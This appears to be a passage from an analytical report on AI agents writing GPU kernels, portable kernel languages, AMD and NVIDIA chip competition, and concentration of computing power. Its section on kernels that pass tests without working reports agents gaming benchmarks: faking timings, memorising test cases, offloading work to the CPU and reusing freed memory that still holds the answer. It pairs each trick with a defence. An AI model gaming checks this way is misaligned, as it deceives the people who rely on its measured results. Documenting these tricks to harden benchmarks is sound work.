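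"Usable" could cover a wide range of speeds. Zhang and colleagues started with an attention kernel that already gave correct results on the similar MI350X, and tuning more than tripled its speed. Brown's rising graph shows that Claude kept improving the software, but the graph has no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how close the result came to the chip's limit.

The comparison with 6 to 12 months is also uneven if the longer period covers everything a new chip needs. Text generation, for example, usually needs its own kernels, as in vLLM. Even with this narrow scope, a few days is remarkably short for a task that traditionally took dozens of engineers months.

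Anthropic and AMD both benefit from the story. Anthropic sells Claude, and AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of a large chip deal (AMD, 2026). *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already using MI355X chips when the companies announced the deal, which makes it more likely that the port had practical value.

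### A model in place of Triton's compiler

Costa and colleagues publish the speeds missing from Anthropic's account, but only for NVIDIA's chips. They tested twelve common kernels on three generations of GPU and, on the B200 only, ten kernels from recent research papers. The baseline was Triton 3.6.0 with autotuned settings.

| Kernel | Speed relative to Triton |
|---|---|
| Simple functions applied to each element | About 1.00 |
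| Softmax | 1.08 to 1.29 |
| Convolution | 1.17 to 2.23 |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 0.83 on the H100, about 1.00 on the L40S and B200 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 1.61 on the H100, 1.15 on the L40S, about 1.00 on the B200 |
| FlashAttention, on the B200 | 1.08 to 1.37 in five runs |
| BitDelta, which uses one-bit weights, on the B200 | 3.34 |

The largest gains came from reorganising the work in ways that Triton's compiler doesn't. For BitDelta, the model's kernel unpacked the one-bit weights directly into the form the matrix unit needs. For FlashAttention, the kernel gave each thread a complete row of scores, so threads didn't have to exchange values to find the row's maximum and sum.

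Plain Triton is a weak baseline for attention on the B200. In the tests described earlier, its attention kernel ran at about 42% of FlashAttention-4's speed. If the newer Triton baseline performed similarly, a kernel 1.37 times as fast would reach about 58% of FlashAttention-4's speed. The model's matrix multiplication kernel could also match Triton and be much slower than cuBLAS.

The kernels may also have been in the model's training data, so Costa and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They generated random kernels of about 150 lines that implemented no known algorithm, and the model translated all of them correctly. It also followed the code when translating a kernel whose name and code matched one function but whose comments asked for another.

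Models have quickly become better at writing kernels. With the same budget, GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, wrote a 16-bit matrix multiplication that ran at 73% of Triton's speed. Two later models reached 87%, another reached 97%, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to match Triton. A simple kernel usually cost under $1.50, and a convolution or matrix multiplication about $5 to $12. That is far more than running a compiler costs, but the user pays it only once per kernel. Each kernel suits only the matrix sizes and chip it was written for, so a new size may mean paying again.

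### Real projects and less familiar chips

Translating a finished kernel is easier than changing a large program that other people maintain. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took 31 tasks from changes that engineers made to projects such as PyTorch and vLLM. Each kernel a model wrote had to pass the project's unit tests, preserve the accuracy of the AI model that used it, and keep the whole system within 2% of the speed of the engineers' version.

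The four models tested, one of them in two modes, succeeded on an average of 18.7% of tasks. The best, Qwen3.5, completed 8 of the 31 tasks. The models did worst on tasks with no existing Triton kernel to start from, succeeding on 5.5%. About two-thirds of the kernels that failed unit tests broke Triton's rules. For example, one used `tl.min`, which finds the smallest number in a block, instead of `tl.minimum`, which compares two values.

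All these models date from March 2026 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra has since clearly outperformed one of them, GPT-5.4, at writing PTX, so current models would probably score higher. The tests also ran on RTX 3090s, so they show little about the newest chips.

Models have seen much less code for Huawei's Ascend chips than for GPUs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Ascend C directly, only 13.0% of its kernels were correct. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) first has a model write the kernel in a concise language similar to Triton, in which each step copies data in, computes, or copies data out. The model then translates the program into Ascend C in up to four passes. After each pass, the system compiles the code and returns any errors.

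Of 52 kernels, 47 were correct and 24 ran at least as fast as PyTorch's standard versions. All five reduction kernels were correct, but none reached 80% of PyTorch's speed. The tests left out matrix multiplication and convolution, the most important kernels for most AI models, because Ascend's matrix cores have a more complicated programming interface.

Engineers can also use the generated code as a starting point. Two kernels that AscendCraft produced for a new DeepSeek model design ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as PyTorch. Within a day, an experienced developer working with an AI model raised these speedups to as much as 15.9 and 7.2 times.

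On Intel's GPUs, Xe-Forge sped up 67% of 97 test programs from KernelBench, a widely used collection of kernel-writing tasks. The average speed-up over PyTorch was 1.17 times (a geometric mean), but nine programs ran more than five times as fast, and one ran 82 times as fast. Some rewrites that Xe-Forge looks for have nothing to do with Intel's hardware. Suppose a program multiplies x by the transpose of W and then adds up each row of the result. It can add up the columns of W first, because

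Σⱼ Σₖ xᵢₖWⱼₖ = Σₖ xᵢₖ(Σⱼ Wⱼₖ).

For 4096 by 4096 matrices, this replaces 69 billion multiply-adds with about 17 million, plus a similar number of additions. Such a speed-up comes mostly from removing wasteful arithmetic in the test program, and a well-written model would have little of it to remove.

### Kernels that pass tests without working

A unit test compares a kernel's output with a reference on a limited set of inputs and allows small differences because rounding varies, so a kernel with a subtle numerical error can pass. In RealisticTritonBench, 43.2% of kernels passed every unit test, but fewer than half of those preserved the accuracy of the AI model that used them. Running the whole model catches such errors because they can build up over many layers, but takes much longer than a unit test.

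Agents can also learn to exploit the test itself, since they receive a higher score for any change that makes the measured time shorter. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, a benchmark from Huawei for Ascend kernels, list several tricks and their defences:

| Trick | Why a simple test misses it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the vendor's own library | The answer is correct and arrives quickly | Check that the submitted kernel did the work |
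| Saving old outputs or memorising test cases | The same inputs come up again | Use hidden cases and fresh inputs |
| Moving the work to the CPU | The chip's timer doesn't measure it | Give no credit for speed unless the kernel ran on the chip |
| Returning an object that delays the calculation | Timing can end before the work starts | Require finished numbers |
| Changing the timing functions | The recorded time is false | Keep those functions out of the kernel's reach |

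Some kernels have passed tests without computing anything. The test program calculates the right answer, then releases the memory that holds it. The kernel allocates memory for its output, gets the same space and returns it unchanged, with the right answer still in it. CANN Bench runs each operator in a fresh process, which helps prevent this. It can also repeat a test with new inputs shifted by 0.01, but its standard leaderboard runs don't use this option.

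CANN Bench has 53 operators, each with about 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones. At least half the public cases have awkward row lengths, including prime numbers, so a kernel that only works on convenient sizes loses points.

The benchmark also calculates a minimum possible time for each case from the chip's specifications, much as the roofline model does. The performance score is

score = (baseline − limit) / ((kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit)),

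where each term is a time. If PyTorch takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 40, a kernel that takes 60 scores 0.75. One that takes 30 would score 1.2, and the benchmark flags it for review because no real kernel should beat the limit. Either the estimate is wrong or the kernel has cheated. Gao and colleagues describe the benchmark in detail but report no model's scores on it.

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence of correctness than any number of tests. Costa and colleagues used Volta, a program that follows every thread using symbols instead of numbers to check that two kernels compute the same formula. The original Volta didn't support the newest NVIDIA instructions, so requiring a proof made the kernels much slower. On the B200, the fastest matrix multiplication kernel with a proof ran at 24% of Triton's speed, while the fastest one that had passed only numerical tests ran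 at 103%. For FlashAttention, the figures were 78% and 137%.

After Costa and colleagues extended Volta, it could verify the unrestricted kernels for ten of the twelve common operations and six of the ten from recent papers. The extension increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and a mistake in that code could make Volta accept an incorrect kernel. Volta treats numbers as exact, so its proofs don't rule out rounding errors, and users still need numerical tests.

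### Whether portable languages are still necessary

Developers accept slower portable kernels mainly because expert code for every chip costs too much. If an agent can write that code for $10, a company could have a separate, fast kernel for each chip and no longer need portable source code. Costa and colleagues suggest that AI could replace much of the conventional compiler on new chips, which would otherwise need years of work on a backend. The analyst Austin Lyons, quoted by 李, goes further and says the era of CUDA's moat is over.

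Price is unlikely to prevent teams from using AI models to write a separate kernel for each matrix shape. Meta's recommendation models use thousands of shapes, and at $10 per kernel, covering 5,000 of them would cost $50,000 per chip. Checking and maintaining the kernels would be much harder. A bug in an algorithm might affect all 5,000, and a team would have to generate and test them again instead of fixing one Triton kernel.

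AscendCraft supports the opposite conclusion, that agents make short, high-level languages more useful. Programs in these languages have fewer details to get wrong, and engineers can read them. The language accounts for only part of the rise from 13.0% to 90.4% correct, because AscendCraft also gave the model examples written by experts and let it fix compiler errors. Gao and colleagues report that EvoKernel, which keeps a memory of earlier attempts, raised correctness on Ascend from 11% to 83%. Good examples and feedback may therefore help as much as a simpler language. Agents can also struggle with a short language when they don't know its rules, as the models that misused `tl.min` did.

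Costa and colleagues' experiment shows a role for portable languages even if AI replaces their compilers. The Triton kernel specified the computation for the model, and the PTX was tested against its output. A company could likewise keep one readable Triton or TileLang program and have agents generate fast code from it for each chip. If a generated kernel failed, the company could run the slower original instead.

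This combination seems more likely than either extreme, at least while proofs cover only some kernels. A fairer comparison would have the same model write kernels for several makers' chips, both in Triton and in each chip's own language, with the same budget and examples. If the chip-specific kernels were just as reliable and clearly faster, the case for writing portable ones would be much weaker.

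### Agents that improve CUDA code

The same methods also produce faster kernels for NVIDIA's chips. Spoczynski and colleagues describe AVO, an NVIDIA system in which an agent worked on an attention kernel for the B200 for seven days without human help. The agent edited CUDA and PTX directly, and its kernels ran up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. It then adapted the kernel to a related kind of attention in 30 minutes. Another system, CUDA Agent, beat PyTorch's compiler on every task in the first two levels of KernelBench and on 92% of tasks in the third.

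Such gains can widen the gap a buyer sees between portable and NVIDIA-specific kernels. If a portable attention kernel runs at 90% of FlashAttention-4's speed and an agent makes FlashAttention-4 10.5% faster, the unchanged portable kernel drops to 81% of the best available speed. Users can also have an agent optimize the portable kernel, and AMD already has tools for this. One of them, GEAK-v2, made Triton kernels on AMD's GPUs up to 2.59 times as fast.

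Chipmakers whose chips have had less tuning probably have more to gain from AI tuning. On Intel's B70, it at least doubled the speed of every attention kernel tested, while a week of work on NVIDIA's best attention code made it at most about 10% faster. AI agents may therefore narrow the speed gap between NVIDIA and other chipmakers at first, even though NVIDIA has them too.

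## Moving whole training and serving systems off NVIDIA

A system with fast kernels can still be slow or unreliable, because training or serving a large model also depends on communication between chips, reliable hardware, and software that divides the work among many chips. Meta has published a detailed account of moving a large training system to AMD chips. SemiAnalysis runs public benchmarks that compare AMD's chips with NVIDIA's for serving language models.

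### Meta's recommendation models on AMD's chips

Meta trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs. These models predict which posts or ads a person will respond to. They combine ordinary neural-network layers with huge tables of numbers that represent users and items.

Zhang and colleagues compared ten production models on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's B200, using the same number of chips and the same batch size (the number of examples processed at once). The MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's throughput, with individual models ranging from 82% to 130%. Six of the ten ran more slowly on the MI350X and the median was about 97%, but a few large gains raised the average.

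Meta's AMD fleet runs many separate jobs, each on 8 to 128 GPUs. Training the largest language models requires thousands of chips to work together on one job, which strains the network more. Meta has also trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs, but left the detailed results for a later paper.

### What made the ported models faster

Meta's largest gain over a direct port, 1.5 times the throughput, came from a model that ranks posts in a feed. Changes to how Meta trained the model accounted for a factor of 1.26. Faster kernels supplied the rest, a factor of about 1.19. Meta also measured gains in other parts of the system:

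| Area | What Meta changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training set-up | Larger batches, less recomputation, more data in GPU memory | 1.26 times the throughput on the feed model |
| Kernels | Tuning by AI agents | 1.6 to 2 times the speed of the tuned kernels |
| Communication | AMD's RCCL library | From half of NCCL's speed to within 10–15% of it |
| Mathematical libraries | A routine used by the Shampoo training method | Speed comparable to the B200's |
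| Power control | Short bursts above 1,000 watts | 3% to 6% more training throughput |

Most of the changes to the training set-up exploit the MI350X's larger memory, 288 GB against the B200's 180 GB. When memory is short, training software discards some intermediate results and recomputes them later. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, the MI350X kept them all and processed 96.4 examples per second, while the B200 had to recompute many of them and processed 71.5. Larger batches also help. One model that recommends friends ran 26% faster with twice the batch size and 51% faster with six times the batch size.

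Meta's agents match each kernel's bottleneck to a list of known fixes. They succeeded on more than 80% of the dozens of Triton kernels that Meta gave them. In one attention kernel, threads were using slow atomic instructions to add to the same gradients. The kernel's backward pass took 32 milliseconds, about twice as long as on an NVIDIA B200. An agent rewrote the kernel to add up the gradients in registers and store them once, which cut the backward pass to 14 milliseconds and made the whole model train 25% faster.

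RCCL, AMD's communication library, inherited a protocol from NVIDIA's NCCL that sends data in 128-byte packets, each with a flag that the receiver checks to see whether the data has arrived. AMD's chips handle memory in 64-byte lines, so they split every packet in two. Meta and AMD switched to a 64-byte packet with 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag, which doubled the speed of two common operations. The old packet size worked on AMD but was slow, like the NVIDIA tile sizes that remain in translated kernels.

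The gain from power bursts depends on Meta's own servers, which can supply more burst power than the industry standard requires, so other buyers of the same chip may not get this gain.

### How far Meta's result applies elsewhere

Meta limited the B200 to 750 watts so that it could cool the chip with air, and limited the MI350X to 1,000. The AMD chip could therefore draw a third more power for nearly the same throughput, or about 24% less throughput per watt. The B200 would probably be faster at its usual 1,000 watts, at least on arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues accept that the B200 is more efficient, but say that the MI350X costs less overall because power is a small share of the total. A company that can't get enough electricity might still choose the B200.

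Matrix multiplication took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X. One cause is TF32, an NVIDIA number format that the MI350X has to emulate with three 16-bit multiplications. This explains most of the result for the slowest model, at 82%. The rest of the gap comes partly from AMD's less mature library. In many of the recommendation models, faster attention kernels and table lookups made up for the slower matrix multiplication.

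Language models may not do enough work besides matrix multiplication to make up the difference. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 60% of a model's running time on a B200 and 1.3 times as long on an MI350X. To tie, the MI350X would have to finish everything else in 55% of the time the B200 takes for it. Models that use 16-bit numbers throughout avoid the TF32 penalty, so their gap may be smaller.

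Twelve of the study's 58 authors work at AMD. According to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), Meta also benefits from a credible second supplier and can earn AMD stock by buying enough AMD chips. Still, Meta had spent years tuning these models for NVIDIA, so the B200 baseline probably wasn't weak. Meta's decision to run production training on the MI350X is also stronger evidence than a benchmark alone.

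### Checking that both chips train the same model

Two chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round differently. Over a long training run, these small differences could build up or hide a real error. Meta trained tens of models on both makers' chips and found that the training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by no more than 0.3%.

Faulty chips are harder to detect because a chip can occasionally flip a bit and return a wrong number without crashing. Larger clusters have more of these errors. Meta's software repeats training steps and checks whether the results change. If a server seems faulty, the software compares results from all its GPUs to find the one whose result differs, then takes the server out of use. Meta also runs this check on new servers, where it caught more than twice as many such errors as AMD's own tool.

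The failure rate for training on the MI350X has fallen by more than half from its peak and is approaching the rate on Meta's NVIDIA chips, though Zhang and colleagues don't give either rate. Meta also had to build monitoring tools for AMD to match those it already had for NVIDIA. A smaller company would have to rely more on AMD for this work, or accept more failed jobs.

### Serving costs by model

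SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark has two main kinds of test. The older one uses separate requests, typically with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. AgentX, introduced in August 2026, replays 393 recorded sessions with AI coding agents. The median input is 142,000 tokens, most of which the server has already processed in earlier turns, and the median output is 444 tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra 2026, *AgentX*).

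The cost per token is the hourly cost of a chip divided by the number of tokens it processes in an hour. In SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on MI355X*, for example, each chip processed 18,266 tokens per second while giving each user 50 tokens per second. That is about 66 million tokens an hour. At $0.023 per million tokens, this implies a cost of about $1.50 per chip-hour. The token count includes input tokens, so the cost per million isn't comparable with the price of output tokens alone. The cost also assumes a very large buyer that owns its chips.

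The results differ greatly between models. In the table, SGLang is an open-source serving program similar to vLLM, and ATOM is AMD's own serving program. NVIDIA sells the GB300 in racks of 72 GPUs.

| Model | Test | AMD's MI355X against NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Separate requests, May 2026 | Up to 40% cheaper per token than the B200, both with SGLang |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agent sessions | Matched the B200 with vLLM per dollar until 21 August, then fell behind |
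| Kimi K3 | Agent sessions | With ATOM, beat the GB300 with vLLM per dollar at response times of 40 to 60 seconds |
| GLM 5.3 | Agent sessions | Up to five times as expensive per token, with SGLang at 150 tokens per second per user |
| Qwen3.5 | Agent sessions | NVIDIA over 20 times better with SGLang, at 90 tokens per second per user |
| MiniMax M3 | Agent sessions | Far behind NVIDIA |

The GLM-5 figure comes from SemiAnalysis' index of its benchmark articles. Most of these results show one side at its best point, and a different response speed can change which side wins. The cost figures can also mislead when some chips process prompts and others generate text, because SemiAnalysis then calculates cost per chip of one type rather than across all the chips.

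Software alone can change how chips rank. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the B200 passed the MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Pro because NVIDIA and the vLLM company Inferact improved vLLM. On GLM 5.3, the MI355X did badly with SGLang, but with ATOM it beat the GB300 per dollar in part of the range. Customers can't always use ATOM, because it lacks many features they need and most AI labs don't want to run it in production.

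### Why AMD did badly on long sessions

In July, Shan and colleagues wrote that AMD had caught up with the B200 on MiniMax M3. A month later, Quilici and colleagues called AMD's software performance on the same model "horrible", especially with long inputs. They blamed AMD's managers for rewarding engineers only for tuning short, separate requests. SemiAnalysis knows the software well because it works closely with AMD's engineers and says it reports more bugs to them than anyone else.

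vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), by engineers at AMD and Embedded LLM, reports large gains on the older kind of test. With 32 concurrent requests, the MI355X's output on MiniMax M3 rose from 109 to 342 tokens per second per GPU. These gains don't settle the dispute over long sessions, which depend on parts of the system that short requests barely use.

During a session, the server keeps the attention keys and values for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. When GPU memory fills up, it can move some of this data to the CPU's larger memory. NVIDIA's best MiniMax M3 set-ups offloaded data this way with more than 20 sessions at a time, but none of AMD's did. Until version 7.14, ROCm had no function for batching many of these copies, so vLLM had to make them one by one, a limitation that a faster attention kernel wouldn't have fixed.

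AMD also lacked good support for splitting one long input across several chips. vLLM listed the feature as unsupported on every AMD backend, although ATOM had a version that reduced the average wait for the first token by 35% to 43%.

### Fast systems that give wrong answers

A serving system often processes prompts on one group of chips and generates text on another, so it has to send the stored keys and values from the first group to the second. vLLM's first AMD version for MiniMax M3 treated every layer as if it stored this data in the same arrangement, but the model uses three. The transfers finished and the throughput looked healthy, yet the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell to about 0.1%. The engineers fixed the problem by working out the arrangement for each layer.

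Other errors appear only under a particular load. Shan and colleagues describe a DeepSeek-R1 set-up on AMD that scored about 94% on the same problems at most loads but about 80% with 64 requests at a time. In July the bug was still open, and AMD had declined to make it a priority. NVIDIA's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, also crashed in five of seven AgentX runs until engineers removed some faulty kernel options. Anyone who switches chips therefore has to test the accuracy of the answers as well as the speed, with realistic numbers of users.

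Dividing the chips badly between prompt processing and text generation can also make a working system too slow to use. In an early MiniMax M3 setup, eight GPUs processed prompts and eight generated text. Requests queued for prompt processing, and users typically waited 223 seconds for the first token. A later setup used two groups of four GPUs for prompts and one group of four for text, and the wait fell to 1.3 seconds. The later test also had half as many requests and faster software, but the extra capacity for prompts cleared the queue.

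### Links between chips

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts per layer. Spreading them over 64 GPUs instead of eight cuts the number on each GPU from 32 to four, which leaves more memory for users' sessions. But tokens then have to travel to whichever GPUs hold their experts, so the links between the GPUs must be fast.

Each B200 can send 900 gigabytes per second to other GPUs in its server, compared with 538 for the MI350X. NVIDIA sells racks that join 72 GPUs with fast links, whereas AMD's MI355X servers join eight. NVIDIA reports that spreading a mixture-of-experts model's experts across more GPUs can raise each GPU's output by up to 2.28 times. For models that benefit this much, a buyer who moves to the MI355X can't make up the difference by tuning kernels.

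AMD's competing rack, Helios, connects 72 MI455X GPUs, each with 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the others. In July, Shan and colleagues expected production to start slowly, partly because of unreliable connections inside the rack. AMD's software for spreading experts across many GPUs didn't yet run on Helios. Racks aren't always the better purchase, though, since ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's own racks on MiniMax M3.

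### Support when a new model appears

Companies that serve open models want to offer each new one as soon as it is released. AMD used to be far behind NVIDIA in supporting them. Its first public set-up for running DeepSeek-R1 with separate groups of GPUs for processing prompts and generating text appeared in January 2026, months after NVIDIA's. AMD had such a set-up for MiniMax M3 on release day. However, a model that runs on release day may work only for some uses. Kimi K3 ran on AMD's MI355X immediately with short inputs, but in the first week vLLM was unusable on AMD for long sessions.

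The first version is often very slow. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran on the MI355X at 20.4 tokens per second per GPU the day after its April release. After 26 days it reached 2,256, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. Engineers used kernels in TileLang, Triton and FlyDSL for part of this work. The 110-fold gain mostly reflects a very weak start, since each user initially got only 2.4 tokens per second. NVIDIA's GB300 also improved about fivefold on the model between April and June, according to PyTorch, but its first version was already usable.

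SemiAnalysis now uses AI agents on release day to set up new models, find errors in vLLM and SGLang, and write fixes. Each agent needs chips to test its code, and Shan and colleagues say AMD's engineers don't have enough. They estimate that NVIDIA's stable clusters for internal development are more than ten times as large as AMD's. In July, AMD's managers took chips away from the team building automatic vLLM tests, which are meant to catch changes that break AMD support before they reach users.

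## Effects on the concentration of computing power

Meta and Anthropic have moved important work to AMD's chips, but both have large engineering budgets and need a huge amount of computing power. Whether portable software spreads computing power more widely depends on what it does for other buyers and on who controls the supply now. A few companies design AI chips, even fewer manufacture them, and another small group owns most of them. Kernel languages mainly affect competition among the designers.

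### Who designs, makes and owns the chips

Analysts often compare chips in H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of NVIDIA's H100, so Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI.) Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses this unit for five designers' shipments in the last quarter of 2025:

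| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts NVIDIA's share of AI computing power at about 60% in November 2026, while 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese news article, puts its share of the accelerator market at about 90%. The higher figure probably covers mainly chips for sale, which would exclude most TPUs, since Google built them for its own data centres. The 90% figure is more relevant to a company that wants to buy chips outright.

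The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of custom chips to rise by 44.6% in 2026, against 16.1% for GPUs, and expects servers built around custom chips to make up 27.8% of the AI server market, according to aibrief (2026). But NVIDIA's reported data-centre revenue also grew by 110% on the year before, to $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. NVIDIA may even be strengthening its position in inference, where switching should be easiest, according to *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026).

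Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. As penchan-co points out, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips in its advanced factories. These chips also need the same kind of advanced packaging, called CoWoS, which joins the processor to its memory. Huawei is the main exception, because US export controls keep it out of TSMC's most advanced factories.

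Most of the finished chips belong to a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or five million H100 equivalents, and TPUs accounted for almost four million of those, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The TPU has therefore reduced the share of computing power that comes from NVIDIA's designs, but it has also made Google the largest owner of computing power.

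The companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Five leading developers together, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Their share could rise quickly. If two companies had 20% between them and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Cheaper porting would do nothing to stop this, and it might help those two companies find enough chips.

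### Large orders for other companies' chips

Anthropic has made the largest known commitments to chips that aren't NVIDIA's. Its October 2026 stock-market filing lists $542 billion to $567 billion of future spending on computing, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, puts the total near $800 billion, probably because he counts leases differently, and links about half of it to TPUs. These are some of the largest orders and plans:

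| Buyer | What it is buying | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leases on TPU systems through Broadcom, which helps Google design them | $161.2 billion over five years |
| Anthropic | Google Cloud services, partly on TPUs | $114.5 billion |
| Anthropic | More TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated |
| OpenAI | AMD GPUs | 6 gigawatts |
| OpenAI | TPUs | Planned, terms unknown |
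| Oracle | TPUs to rent to its cloud customers from 2027 | Undisclosed |

Anthropic can't easily back out of its cloud contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that, according to an amended filing in November, Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, even for capacity it never uses. It owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, and pays only as the companies deliver the capacity.

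These orders mostly add to NVIDIA's sales rather than replace them. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, all of it on NVIDIA's GPUs. According to Parekh, Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on NVIDIA's servers through 2030.

The orders are also weak evidence of the effect of portable kernel languages, because Anthropic and OpenAI could pay for porting with or without Triton. Anthropic uses its own software to divide its work among Trainium, TPU, NVIDIA and AMD chips, and says this software took years of significant investment to build. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the tuning of its models for TPUs.

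Financing can tie a buyer to a chip as firmly as software does. If a customer's loan depends on one company's hardware, portable kernels don't free the customer to switch. NVIDIA agreed in August to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only NVIDIA's chips. Lenders have also provided roughly $35 billion for Anthropic's leased TPU systems, and Broadcom has agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI.

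### When switching pays

Suppose a company's work needs N NVIDIA chips at a price of P_NVIDIA each. A rival's chip costs P_rival and delivers a fraction e of the NVIDIA chip's speed on that work, so the company needs N/e of them. Porting costs S. Switching saves money if

N × P_rival / e + S < N × P_NVIDIA.

The most the company can spend on porting without losing money is therefore N × (P_NVIDIA − P_rival/e). In an example with invented prices, an NVIDIA chip costs $40,000, a rival chip costs $28,000, and e = 0.8. Matching one NVIDIA chip then takes 1.25 rival chips, which cost $35,000, so each replacement saves $5,000. A company replacing 100,000 NVIDIA chips can spend up to $500 million on porting, while one replacing 1,000 can spend only $5 million. At e = 0.7, the rival chips needed to match one NVIDIA chip cost $40,000, so switching saves nothing even if porting is free.

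Lock-in is therefore stronger for small buyers, because the savings grow with the number of chips but most of the porting cost doesn't. A kernel costs about as much to write for 1,000 chips as for 100,000. Large buyers can also afford to raise e, since going from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth $389 million to the buyer of 100,000 chips and $3.9 million to the buyer of 1,000. Meta got its recommendation models to run about equally fast on AMD's and NVIDIA's chips with its own engineers and a lot of help from AMD.

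Shared software spreads S over many users, though it may lower e. Suppose kernels written for the rival chip cost $20 million and reach e = 0.9, while adapting to shared portable kernels costs $1 million. If the portable kernels run at 90% of the speed of the chip-specific ones, they reach e = 0.81.

| | Special kernels | Shared kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per NVIDIA chip replaced, before porting | $8,889 | $5,432 |
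| Net result for 1,000 chips | $11.1 million loss | $4.4 million gain |
| Net result for 100,000 chips | $869 million gain | $542 million gain |

In this example, the small buyer can switch only with the shared kernels, and the large buyer is still better off writing its own. Portable languages therefore help most the companies that couldn't otherwise switch, as long as somebody else keeps the shared kernels fast. So far, large companies such as Meta, IBM and AMD have often done that work.

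Some start-ups want to sell porting as a service. Luminal, which raised $23 million in November 2026, is building a compiler that times many ways of running a model on a chip and keeps the fastest. It is also building a cloud service that runs customers' models. *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Luminal's customers as developers who find NVIDIA's chips too expensive but don't want to spend months on tuning. If 100 buyers with 1,000 chips each split the cost of a $20 million port, each would pay $200,000. They would then depend on Luminal, but a compiler is easier to replace than a data centre full of chips.

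There is little sign yet that small users have moved away from NVIDIA. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that researchers who describe their hardware in open papers still mostly name NVIDIA's chips. Mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled in a year, but only from 251 to 472, while Apple's chips had 998 mentions. These counts are a rough guide at best, because papers lag behind purchases and often come from universities that use whatever chips they already have.

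The formula also overstates the benefit of switching because it omits the building, servers and electricity that every chip needs. Suppose these add $10,000 per chip for both makers. At e = 0.8, replacing one NVIDIA chip with the rival's chips then costs $47,500, compared with $50,000 for the NVIDIA chip, so the saving is half what the formula gives. If they add $20,000 per chip, the saving disappears. Porting costs also recur when the buyer adopts a new model design or a new generation of chips.

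NVIDIA can respond on price, too. In the example with e = 0.8, it could cancel the rival's advantage by cutting its price from $40,000 to $35,000. If the chip earned NVIDIA's company-wide gross margin of 74.8% before the cut, it would cost about $10,000 to make, and the margin after the cut would still be about 71%. Portable software could then save buyers a lot of money without changing NVIDIA's market share. NVIDIA's gross margin was higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, so such price cuts haven't happened on a large scale. The company expects a margin of 71% to 72% for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), but the cost of introducing new products could explain the drop as easily as competition could.

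### Why software can't add supply

A buyer that switches from NVIDIA to AMD or Google still depends on TSMC's factories, advanced packaging, and high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of that memory. If these suppliers are already producing as much as they can, a better compiler changes who gets the chips and how efficiently they use them, but doesn't increase the number of chips made.

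NVIDIA has reserved a great deal of this capacity. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Better software won't let AMD ship a million extra chips unless the company ordered the wafers, packaging and memory long before. For a year or more, the chip designers' shares may depend mostly on how much capacity each one reserved.

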